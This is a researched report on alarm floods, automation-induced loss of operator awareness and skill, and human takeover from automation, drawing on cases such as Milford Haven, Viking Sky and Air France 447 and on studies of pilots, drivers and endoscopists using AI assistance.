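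Prioritising alarms reduces the load more than faster reading would. The usual recommendation is that about 5% of alarms should be high priority. If that had been true of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, an operator who looked only at the high-priority ones would have received 1.25 a minute, a busy but manageable load of about 0.6. In the plants the Energy Institute describes, however, 35% of alarms were high priority. At that proportion, the same flood would have brought almost nine high-priority alarms a minute and a load of 4.4, so an operator using the colour coding to pick them out still could not have kept up. ABB also cites Milford Haven to argue that high-priority alarms get proper attention only if there are few of them.

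Operators scan for familiar names, dismiss alarms in groups and look at the process displays instead of working through the queue in order. The Energy Institute warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. This is often the best they can do, but they then know from the alarms only that something is wrong, and must find out what it is from the other instruments while preparing to take manual control.

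At Longford, a gas plant in Australia where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 on an ordinary day, which is above the rate that counts as poor, and 8,500 during one incident, or about twelve a minute. The Energy Institute remarks that they had little choice but to ignore them. Longford therefore had both problems, because the daily rate had led operators to distrust alarms and the incident produced a flood.

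### Milford Haven, 1994

An electrical storm on the morning of 24 July 1994 upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, and an explosion followed at 13:23. According to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, staff faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion. In the last eleven minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

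The alarms came once every 2.4 seconds on average. How many of them one operator could have read depends on what counts as reading:

- At five seconds each, enough to take in the words, one operator doing nothing else could have got through 132 of the 275, or 48%.
- At 30 seconds each, enough to check a display and decide whether the alarm mattered, the figure drops to 22, or 8%.
- At the ten minutes that the standards allow for a full response, one operator could have dealt with one alarm.

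A second operator would at best have doubled these numbers, and only if the two had divided the list without overlap. Together they might just have read nearly every message in the time available, but they could not have acted on any of them.

Fewer alarms would not necessarily have prevented the explosion. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several other failures. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and even an operator with time to read every alarm would have had that false reading. The screens gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

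However, the flood and the false reading probably made each other worse. An operator can catch a false reading by comparing it with other measurements, for example by noticing that a vessel keeps filling although its outlet is supposedly open. This takes a few minutes of uninterrupted thought and a display that shows the readings together, and the operators had neither. The early part of the five hours may also have mattered more than the last eleven minutes, because operators need to decide to shut down while there is still time for it to work.

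### Alarm floods on eleven ships

Alarm floods are an even bigger problem on ships than in the refineries for which engineers wrote the limits. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analyses more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels, covering just over 2,000 days of operation. Lloyd's Register is a classification society, a body that checks ships against technical rules.

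Only some of the 40 million events are alarms. The events average about 20,000 a day, whereas the busiest cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, so the logs presumably also record each time an alarm clears or someone acknowledges it. The alarm counts alone are still high. Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) gives a peak of 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, which would take one engineer 39 hours to go through at 30 seconds each.

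Fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour. That benchmark is loose, since it allows five times the target average for a steady plant. Under ABB's performance measures, fewer than 1% of hours should have more than 30 alarms.

One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour and another averaged 77, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). The first ship's average works out to 17.5 alarms every ten minutes, which is above the flood threshold. A few very large bursts could account for much of that, but some floods in the data lasted for hours or even days. The first ship's engineers had estimated about 22 alarms an hour. They may have stopped noticing most of the alarms, or counted a repeating alarm only once.

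The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026), a news report on the study, says that crews considered less than 10% of the observed alarms worth acting on. They may have dismissed some alarms that deserved more attention, but their judgement is consistent with the finding that ten alarms on each ship produced, on average, nearly 39% of the total, since an alarm that sounds so often can seldom give the crew new information.

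Eleven ships are a small sample of the world's fleet, and a shipping company that agrees to share its alarm logs may not be typical. Lloyd's Register also sells advice on alarm management, so it benefits somewhat if the problem looks serious. Still, the counts come from the ships' own automation systems, and the margins are so wide that a modest bias would not change the conclusion. The problem also does not seem inherent to ships, since a pilot project on one cruise ship cut the number of alarms almost in half.

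### Silencing and bypassing

Crews cope with alarm floods in ways that can hide the next real fault. The most common is to silence an alarm without acknowledging it. Silencing stops the noise, while acknowledging records that someone has seen the alarm. On many ships, an alarm silenced but not acknowledged cannot sound again, even if the fault clears and comes back worse. Engineers told Lloyd's Register that silencing alarms without acknowledging them was common practice in engine rooms.

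Engineers are tempted to silence a chattering alarm because it stops the noise, whereas an engineer who acknowledges the alarm properly will hear it again within seconds, over and over. But the same sensor may be the only one that would report a real loss of pressure later, and the engineer has taken it out of use without any record.

During one cruise ship's departure, a dedicated observer saw a crew member on watch silence 34 of 42 alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in the same period. Lloyd's Register attributes the difference to alarms that sounded at the same time as others and alarms that the crew member had already silenced without acknowledging. Neither the crew member nor the observer noticed these 64 alarms, 60% of the total, during a manoeuvre when the ship had little room for error.

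Some crews go further and physically bypass alarm circuits. This is more drastic than silencing an alarm because the bypass usually lasts beyond the watch, and the next engineer may not know about it. Many modern ships have unattended machinery spaces, which are engine rooms that run overnight with nobody in them, so an engineer has to get out of bed when an alarm sounds. On the ships in the study that worked this way, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am. An engineer who bypasses a faulty sensor may be trying to stay fit for the next day's watch, as well as acting out of irritation.

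### The *Viking Sky* blackout, 2019

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, with 1,374 people on board, lost all propulsion and steering in a storm off Hustadvika, a dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) estimates that the ship came within a ship's length of running aground.

The ship had left Tromsø two days earlier with one of its four diesel generators out of service. The other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship pitched and rolled, the pipes that drew oil from the tanks sucked in air, the oil pressure fell, and the automatic protection shut down all three generators. About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds.

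The alarm system in the engine control room did not distinguish critical alarms from minor ones, and the investigators concluded that this made it hard to work out what had failed. It took the crew 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running with enough power to move the ship slowly ahead. That gave them at most 2.3 seconds for each of the 1,000 alarms. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken 83 minutes, so the crew must have restored power without reading most of them.

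The flood probably delayed the crew somewhat, but other causes look more important. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority attributes the slow recovery to a stressful situation, a complex control system and a specific sequence of actions that the engineers had to follow. The crew had practised blackouts, but never a full blackout without a standby generator, and the investigators thought that insufficient training had likely contributed to the delay. They listed the alarms as a separate finding, which likely made it harder for the engineers on watch to work effectively.

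A well-designed alarm screen could have shown within seconds that all three generators had stopped for the same reason. But the crew still would not have known the restart sequence, and the ship would still have had too little oil in its tanks and no fourth generator. Practice might also have reduced the harm from the alarm flood, because engineers who know what a blackout looks like can ignore the alarms it sets off and go straight to the generators.

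The more useful alarms had come earlier in the voyage, when low-level alarms sounded for the oil tanks of two of the generators. Nobody added oil to any of the tanks. These alarms relied on inaccurate remote gauges, which the engineers had gradually stopped trusting. The engineers also had no instructions on the correct oil level or alarm settings, and both had probably fallen over time. Simulations suggest that filling the tanks to the highest level recommended by the engine's manufacturer would likely have prevented the blackout.

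Lloyd's Register counts *Viking Sky* among three accidents to which alarm fatigue directly contributed. This fits the days before the blackout if alarm fatigue includes distrust of an inaccurate gauge as well as weariness from too many alarms. It fits the 39 minutes after the blackout less well, because the engineers then had every reason to pay attention but had too much to read. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* rejects some of the investigators' conclusions and recommendations, but it also attributes the blackout to too little oil.

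Even a small delay from the alarms could have mattered, because avoiding a grounding depended on how quickly the crew could restore power. Without its engines, the ship would have run aground before the first tug or rescue helicopter arrived.

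## How high automation erodes awareness and manual skill

The engineers on the *Viking Sky* had practised responding to blackouts, but never the kind they faced. Reliable automation makes such gaps more likely because people seldom practise a job that a machine does for them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the operator's remaining work harder. Her examples came mainly from process plants, with some from aircraft.

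### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automation and stepping in when it fails.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to monitor the process, and someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators are traditionally made to log readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also have to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer can process more factors in less time than a person can, the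 operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Operators who only monitor an automated process do not practise the skills they need to control it manually. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Suppose a heated tank takes two minutes to respond to its steam valve. Someone out of practice opens the valve, sees no change, opens it further, and then has to close it quickly when the full effect arrives. Bainbridge argued that the sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. That person may also be unable to tell whether a fault or their own adjustments are causing the swings.

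The loss of manual skill is made worse because operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tank has a leak that grows by one litre a minute every minute, an automatic valve can keep the level steady by letting in more liquid. If the valve has 20 litres a minute to spare, the level stays constant for 20 minutes. When the operator first sees the level fall, the valve is fully open and the leak has reached 20 litres a minute.

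Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process, which people recall more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice with feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. By the same logic, frequent alarms give an operator practice only if they require work on the process. The petrochemical alarm that sounded 921 times in a week probably taught its operators very little, so a plant with many nuisance alarms can wear people down without keeping them in practice.

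In her paper, Bainbridge argues from other people's experiments and did not test the argument herself. She describes how an operator's knowledge of what the plant is doing now can go out of date within minutes, while skill fades over months or years.

### Losing track of the system

Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were working out what would probably happen next and how they would respond, which takes more than reading the gauges. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has to act without this preparation.

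Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it. Students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and the study compared several levels of control, from manual to fully automatic. Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide for themselves.

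Students with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness, and intermediate levels of automation also preserved manual performance better than full automation did. Workload did not differ significantly between the levels, so it probably does not explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who watches a program choose a route can let information go by without working out what it means, which they would have to do to choose the route themselves.

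The experiment partly supports Bainbridge, but the students in the laboratory had no years of expertise to lose, so it is better evidence about awareness than about skill. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people recover less well from a failure when the automation has also been carrying out the actions. Choosing an action may not be enough to keep someone involved if the machine carries it out.

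Some of the loss of awareness may come from daydreaming. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what kind of thing they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. The figure was 11.7% when they flew by hand with a flight director, which displays the control movements to make, and 6.9% when they flew by hand without one.

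### Losing skill over months and years

Casner and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well the pilots could still fly without automation. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had studied a similar question by training people to fly on instruments and retesting them after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

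The 2014 study examined whether automation had deprived pilots of practice even though they flew regularly. They averaged 17,844 hours of flight time, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. All 16 had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised with the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle all off.

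The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds when flying with the autopilot, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director and 15% when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens quickly, and missed 38% of speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

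Navigation without the computer went much worse. The pilots had to follow radio beacons and a paper chart, a method they had all learned but no longer practised.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude before landing | 3 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
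| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Locating the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, so they had not forgotten the basic procedure. Most of the serious errors came from failing to look at the chart, work out where the aircraft was and prepare for the next step, tasks the computer normally does. Casner told Inside Science that keeping the aircraft's position and next step in mind was "flat-out intellectual work".

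The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said so, but the five who did not check it against the other altimeters strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The pilots had more trouble diagnosing failures than detecting them, so a better alarm might not have helped them much.

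Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, and so missed the practice they could have gained by checking its work. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some people may also be less attentive with or without automation.

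A larger weakness is that the study tested each pilot only once. Nobody knows how well these 16 would have navigated by radio beacon early in their careers, so the decline is an inference, though the 1971 results make it a reasonable one. The pilots also flew with a copilot who was told not to point out mistakes, and on a real flight a colleague would probably have caught some of them. However, all 16 had learned to fly by hand first, so the results cannot settle the concern about later generations. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying may no longer hold if airlines teach less of it.

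### Better in routine work, worse after a failure

Using less automation would reduce these losses but also give up some of its benefits. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions described earlier, from acquiring information to implementing the action, or if it also took on a later function.

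The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers converted the results to ranks and used a correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it compares every pair of automation levels in an experiment:

tau = (pairs in which more automation gave a higher score − pairs in which it gave a lower score) / all pairs

An experiment with three levels has three pairs. If the more automated level scores higher in all three, tau is 1, and if it scores higher in two and lower in one, tau is 0.33. These are the averages:

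| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, performance was better with more automation while the automation worked, and worse after it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. However, results varied between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

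The sharpest loss appeared when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the average for performance after a failure fell to −0.90. This suggests that people cope better with a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure. Both used students and came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. The −0.90 is therefore a weak basis for a design rule, though it is a good reason to study the boundary further.

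Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, found the same trade-off at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. They recruited 16 of the laboratory's employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours in the experiment, mostly running a simulated chemical plant with seven levels, temperatures and concentrations to keep within limits. There were four versions of the plant:

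- In the manual version, the participant worked every pump and valve.
- In the intermediate version, the computer suggested a correction and carried it out if the participant agreed.
- In the adaptable version, the participant chose which sections of the plant to hand over to the computer.
- In the automatic version, the computer ran everything unless the participant intervened.

Occasionally a customer changed an order or a pump failed. The table shows the average number of seconds per minute that at least one reading was out of range.

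| Version | Minute before a changed order | Minute after production restarted | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The ranking of the versions reverses completely after a fault. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped the adaptable version would combine the strengths of the others, but it did so only in routine operation. Safety shutdowns after a fault were about twice as common in the automatic version as in the manual one.

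The figures also show why a designer might still choose full automation. In an ordinary minute, the automatic version spent 5.7 fewer seconds out of range than the manual one, but it spent 10.9 more in the minute after a fault. Two ordinary minutes therefore make up for one fault, and real plants run far longer than that between faults. This calculation assumes that every second out of range is equally harmful, which is wrong if a few extra seconds after a fault can cause an explosion.

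Skill loss cannot explain these results, because the participants ran the plant by hand in every session. Lost awareness may not explain much either. When the researchers froze the screen and asked what had happened in the last three minutes, the average score was 5.81 out of 6 in the manual version and 5.73 in the automatic one. Participants in the automatic version also had to switch the faulty pump to manual before adjusting it, which may account for part of the delay. The experiment may also understate the problem, because participants had two faults in every 20-minute run and knew to expect them, whereas a real operator may go months without one.

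### The dispute over trained professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict what happens in complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students, and in one of the four, military staff did a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of these four experiments, made no difference in two and worsened it in one. None of the three that measured awareness found that more automation affected it.

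Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator. They compared four levels of automation for the operating procedures. The level had no significant effect on routine performance or workload. Awareness improved with more automation, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The effect on awareness was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30. Roughly speaking, the level of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the experiment did not explain.

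One possible reason is that operators who no longer have to work through each step of a procedure have more time to look at the plant, and their training helps them understand what they see. A student who has just learned an invented task may not benefit from spare time in the same way.

This is good evidence against assuming that automation always reduces awareness. But Jamieson and Skraaning give no result for the other half of the trade-off, manual performance after the automation failed. Only one of the four earlier experiments with non-students has such a result, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers. The trade-off is therefore largely untested among professionals rather than refuted.

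Jamieson and Skraaning also object to the idea of levels. They cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had started with rigid levels of cockpit automation and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off in different combinations, which do not fall into a single order from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

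The two researchers were responding to Kaber, who helped to develop the levels approach. He accepts that the evidence is inconsistent but defends the levels as handy and as the best guidance currently available to designers, though he wants a more detailed version. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers Kaber's doubts by arguing that the trade-off model would be more useful for design if it were simplified in some ways and elaborated in others. Endsley also defended the levels, in a 2018 article that SA Technologies lists under the title "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design".

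Neither of the defenders' general points answers the complaint about students. The meta-analysis tested whether participants' expertise changed the trade-off and found no effect, but it included only three experiments with experts, far too few to detect a moderate difference. Even Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may give useful predictions for simple tasks. For a control room with experienced staff, a designer probably has to test the particular system, including what happens when it fails.

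### Doctors who lose their AI assistance

AI that helps doctors read images is a newer case, and unlike with an autopilot, the doctor still does the whole procedure. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI processes the same video and marks suspicious places. Of the four functions, it helps to acquire and analyse information and leaves the decisions to the doctor. The meta-analysis would therefore suggest a fairly small loss when the AI is off.

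In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and the researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after that.

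The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, or 16 to 105 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, so the true effect could be minor or very serious. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, which strongly affect how often doctors find adenomas.

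The study was observational, and no centres were assigned to go without AI for comparison. Other changes over those months, such as in staffing, workload or patient characteristics other than age and sex, could have contributed to the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused it. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the design's limits and call for more research.

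Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was partly responsible. A doctor used to having AI point things out may search less actively, but might recover after a few weeks without it. The drop would then resemble the pilots' wandering thoughts more than a skill lost through years of disuse. The timing fits this explanation, since a few months is not long for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

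Scimex notes that numerous trials have found higher adenoma detection with AI assistance, so the result is not an argument against using the AI while it is available. The risk is to patients whose doctor has come to depend on the AI and has to work without it, for example at another hospital or when the software is down. The data end within a few months of the AI's introduction, so they cannot show whether detection without it kept falling, levelled off or recovered.

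## Handover when time is short and alarms compete

A pilot or driver who takes over from automation may have only seconds, and may need some of them to work out which alarm matters, whereas a doctor who has to work without an AI assistant can usually take longer over the examination.

### The steps of a handover

In *Alarm initiated activities*, Stanton describes how control-room engineers observe an alarm, accept it, analyse it, investigate if they need to, correct the problem and monitor the result. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar sequence for drivers, who also have to move their hands and feet back to the controls. Combining the two sequences gives six steps, and an alarm flood can lengthen nearly all of them.

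| Step | What the person does | What a flood adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realises that something is wrong | Other alarms drown out the new one |
| Find | Picks out the alarm that matters | The person has to read or dismiss the others first |
| Understand | Works out what has happened | Alarms about consequences hide the cause |
| Decide | Chooses a response | Different alarms call for different responses |
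| Act | Reaches the controls and makes the first input | Little, unless the person is busy silencing alarms |
| Stabilise | Brings the system back under steady control | New alarms interrupt, and it is hard to tell whether the response worked |

The time budget runs from the first usable warning to the moment when intervention comes too late. If the person does one step after another, the handover succeeds when:

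notice + find + understand + decide + act + stabilise < time budget

Suppose an operator has 90 seconds to deal with a fault and needs 30 seconds to take over after reaching the right alarm. That alarm is twelfth in the list, and the operator reads from the top at ten seconds an item. The eleven alarms above it take 110 seconds, so the takeover ends at 140 seconds, 50 seconds too late. Faster work at the controls would not help, because the 90 seconds run out before the operator reaches the alarm.

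The operator would succeed with ten seconds to spare if the alarm were sixth in the list. Reading each item in five seconds would also be just fast enough, with the takeover ending at 85 seconds.

This example assumes that the operator works down the list without stopping to deal with anything. According to Stanton, engineers who suspect that an alarm needs investigation may first try a quick correction to see whether the alarm clears. He also cites experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people who were dealing with one fault would not act on another. If the operator spent a minute on one of the earlier alarms, the takeover would end at 200 seconds.

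Sometimes the operator can act before understanding the fault. In one of Stanton's examples, an alarm indicates that a pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the vessel that feeds it may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or a valve may be closed. Stopping the pump protects it in every case, and the operator can look for the cause afterwards. This saves a lot of time, but it requires a response that is safe whatever the cause.

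### How long drivers take

Researchers have often measured takeover time in driving experiments, because they can put people through the same takeover in a simulator. The driver usually gets one clear request and no competing alarms, so these experiments are of little use for estimating how long it takes to find the right alarm.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown.

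Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Takeover time therefore partly measures how long drivers choose to take, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what slows people down. The last column is an interpretation, because the studies did not time each step separately.

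| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time | Step it probably affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster | Notice |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower | Understand |
| Other traffic, instead of an empty road | 0.49 s slower | Decide |
| Device held in the hand | 1.33 s slower | Act |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Several |

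The results for sound, vibration and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice matters for rare failures, because a driver whose car has run without trouble for months is like someone doing a first takeover. Takeovers also took longer at level 3 and above, where the driver may stop watching the road (2.80 seconds on average), than at level 2 (2.14 seconds). A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for urgency and for what the driver was doing.

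*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In the study, 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system until a request came to take over. The drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

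The slowest drivers might have been much quicker in an emergency, so 25.7 seconds does not measure how fast they could be. But the range shows why an average is a poor basis for a time budget, since a large share of drivers would need longer. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers wanted designers to consider the full range of times. Zhang and colleagues found that longer average times came with more variation between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a fair number of drivers probably took more than half a minute.

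### Touching the controls and regaining control

The pooled studies measured takeover time up to the moment the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. At that point the car may still be drifting or heading for an obstacle. A short takeover time can even be a bad sign if the driver grabbed the wheel without looking.

Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues report the average takeover times for the four most common time budgets in that review. Subtracting each takeover time from its budget gives the time left to stabilise the car.

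| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers given four more seconds took about two seconds longer to touch the controls and had about two seconds more afterwards, and both may be useful. In a 2015 review cited by Zhang and colleagues, Radlmayr and Bengler found that drivers with longer time budgets took over more slowly but did it better. They considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and in a 2017 review Walch and colleagues considered ten seconds adequate. Both figures are well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

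### False alarms combined with high automation

These averages do not show how drivers respond after many false requests or when several alarms compete. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that presented takeover signals at different moments, because they could not tell which signal the driver had answered. This made the reaction times easier to interpret but removed the cases most like an alarm flood. The 18 variables they examined did not include the false-alarm rate, and their literature search ended in December 2018.

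Neither the laboratory experiment on faulty aids nor the one on automation levels can show whether false alarms do more harm when automation is high. Dixon and colleagues varied the errors their gauge aid made but kept its level of automation the same, while Le Blanc and colleagues varied the level of automation in their simulated plant but used real faults.

An experiment could test this with four groups, combining few or many false requests with a low or high level of automation, and measure the time to stable control after a real request. At level 2, drivers are already supposed to be watching the road, so a driver who doubts a warning can check it at a glance. At level 3, a driver who has been reading has to work out the traffic situation before judging whether the request is real, so distrust could cause a longer delay. But answering a false request is also practice at taking over, and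 in the driving studies practice made people about a second faster. Frequent false requests might therefore keep some drivers in practice but lead others to wait before responding.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was cruising at night at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit while he rested.

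| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes manual control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 s | He reads out messages from the failure display |
| 46 s | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 40 s | The warning stops, just after the captain returns |
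| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot at the controls mostly kept the nose up, and by the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The pilots noticed the disconnection and took manual control at once, so a takeover time measured to their first input would have looked excellent. Finding the cause was much harder. The aircraft's computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but the failure display listed only the consequences, including the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight controls that removed the normal protection against stalling. Messages also replaced one another quickly as their priorities changed. The operator in the worked example would eventually have reached the right alarm, but none of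 the messages shown to the pilots identified the airspeed problem.

The pilots recognised within about eleven seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but they did not connect this with the unreliable airspeed procedure. They had practised the problem in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many messages that appeared on the real flight. BEA thought the messages may have made the failure seem more complicated than it was. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. Raising the nose is a natural response to that fear, but pilots need to lower it to recover from a stall.

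The cockpit was also noisy. The C-chord, an alert for straying from the selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. A pilot could silence it by pressing an unlit button. After 42 seconds, one of the pilots pressed the lit button beside it, which cancelled a different warning. This may have been a reflex or an attempt to stop the noise. The pilots never mentioned the stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that they had failed to recognise it.

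They may also have heard it and not believed it. In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, turbulence at high altitude had set off brief stall warnings, and crews tended to dismiss them as spurious. BEA thought such warnings could make pilots less likely to believe an alarm they almost never hear otherwise. This resembles the "cry wolf" effect, except that these two pilots had no long history of false stall warnings. A couple of brief warnings after the autopilot disconnected may have been enough to make them doubt the long one.

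Later, the absence of the stall warning also became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stopped the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, some readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. This made lowering the nose appear to be a mistake and raising it appear to be correct, when the reverse was true.

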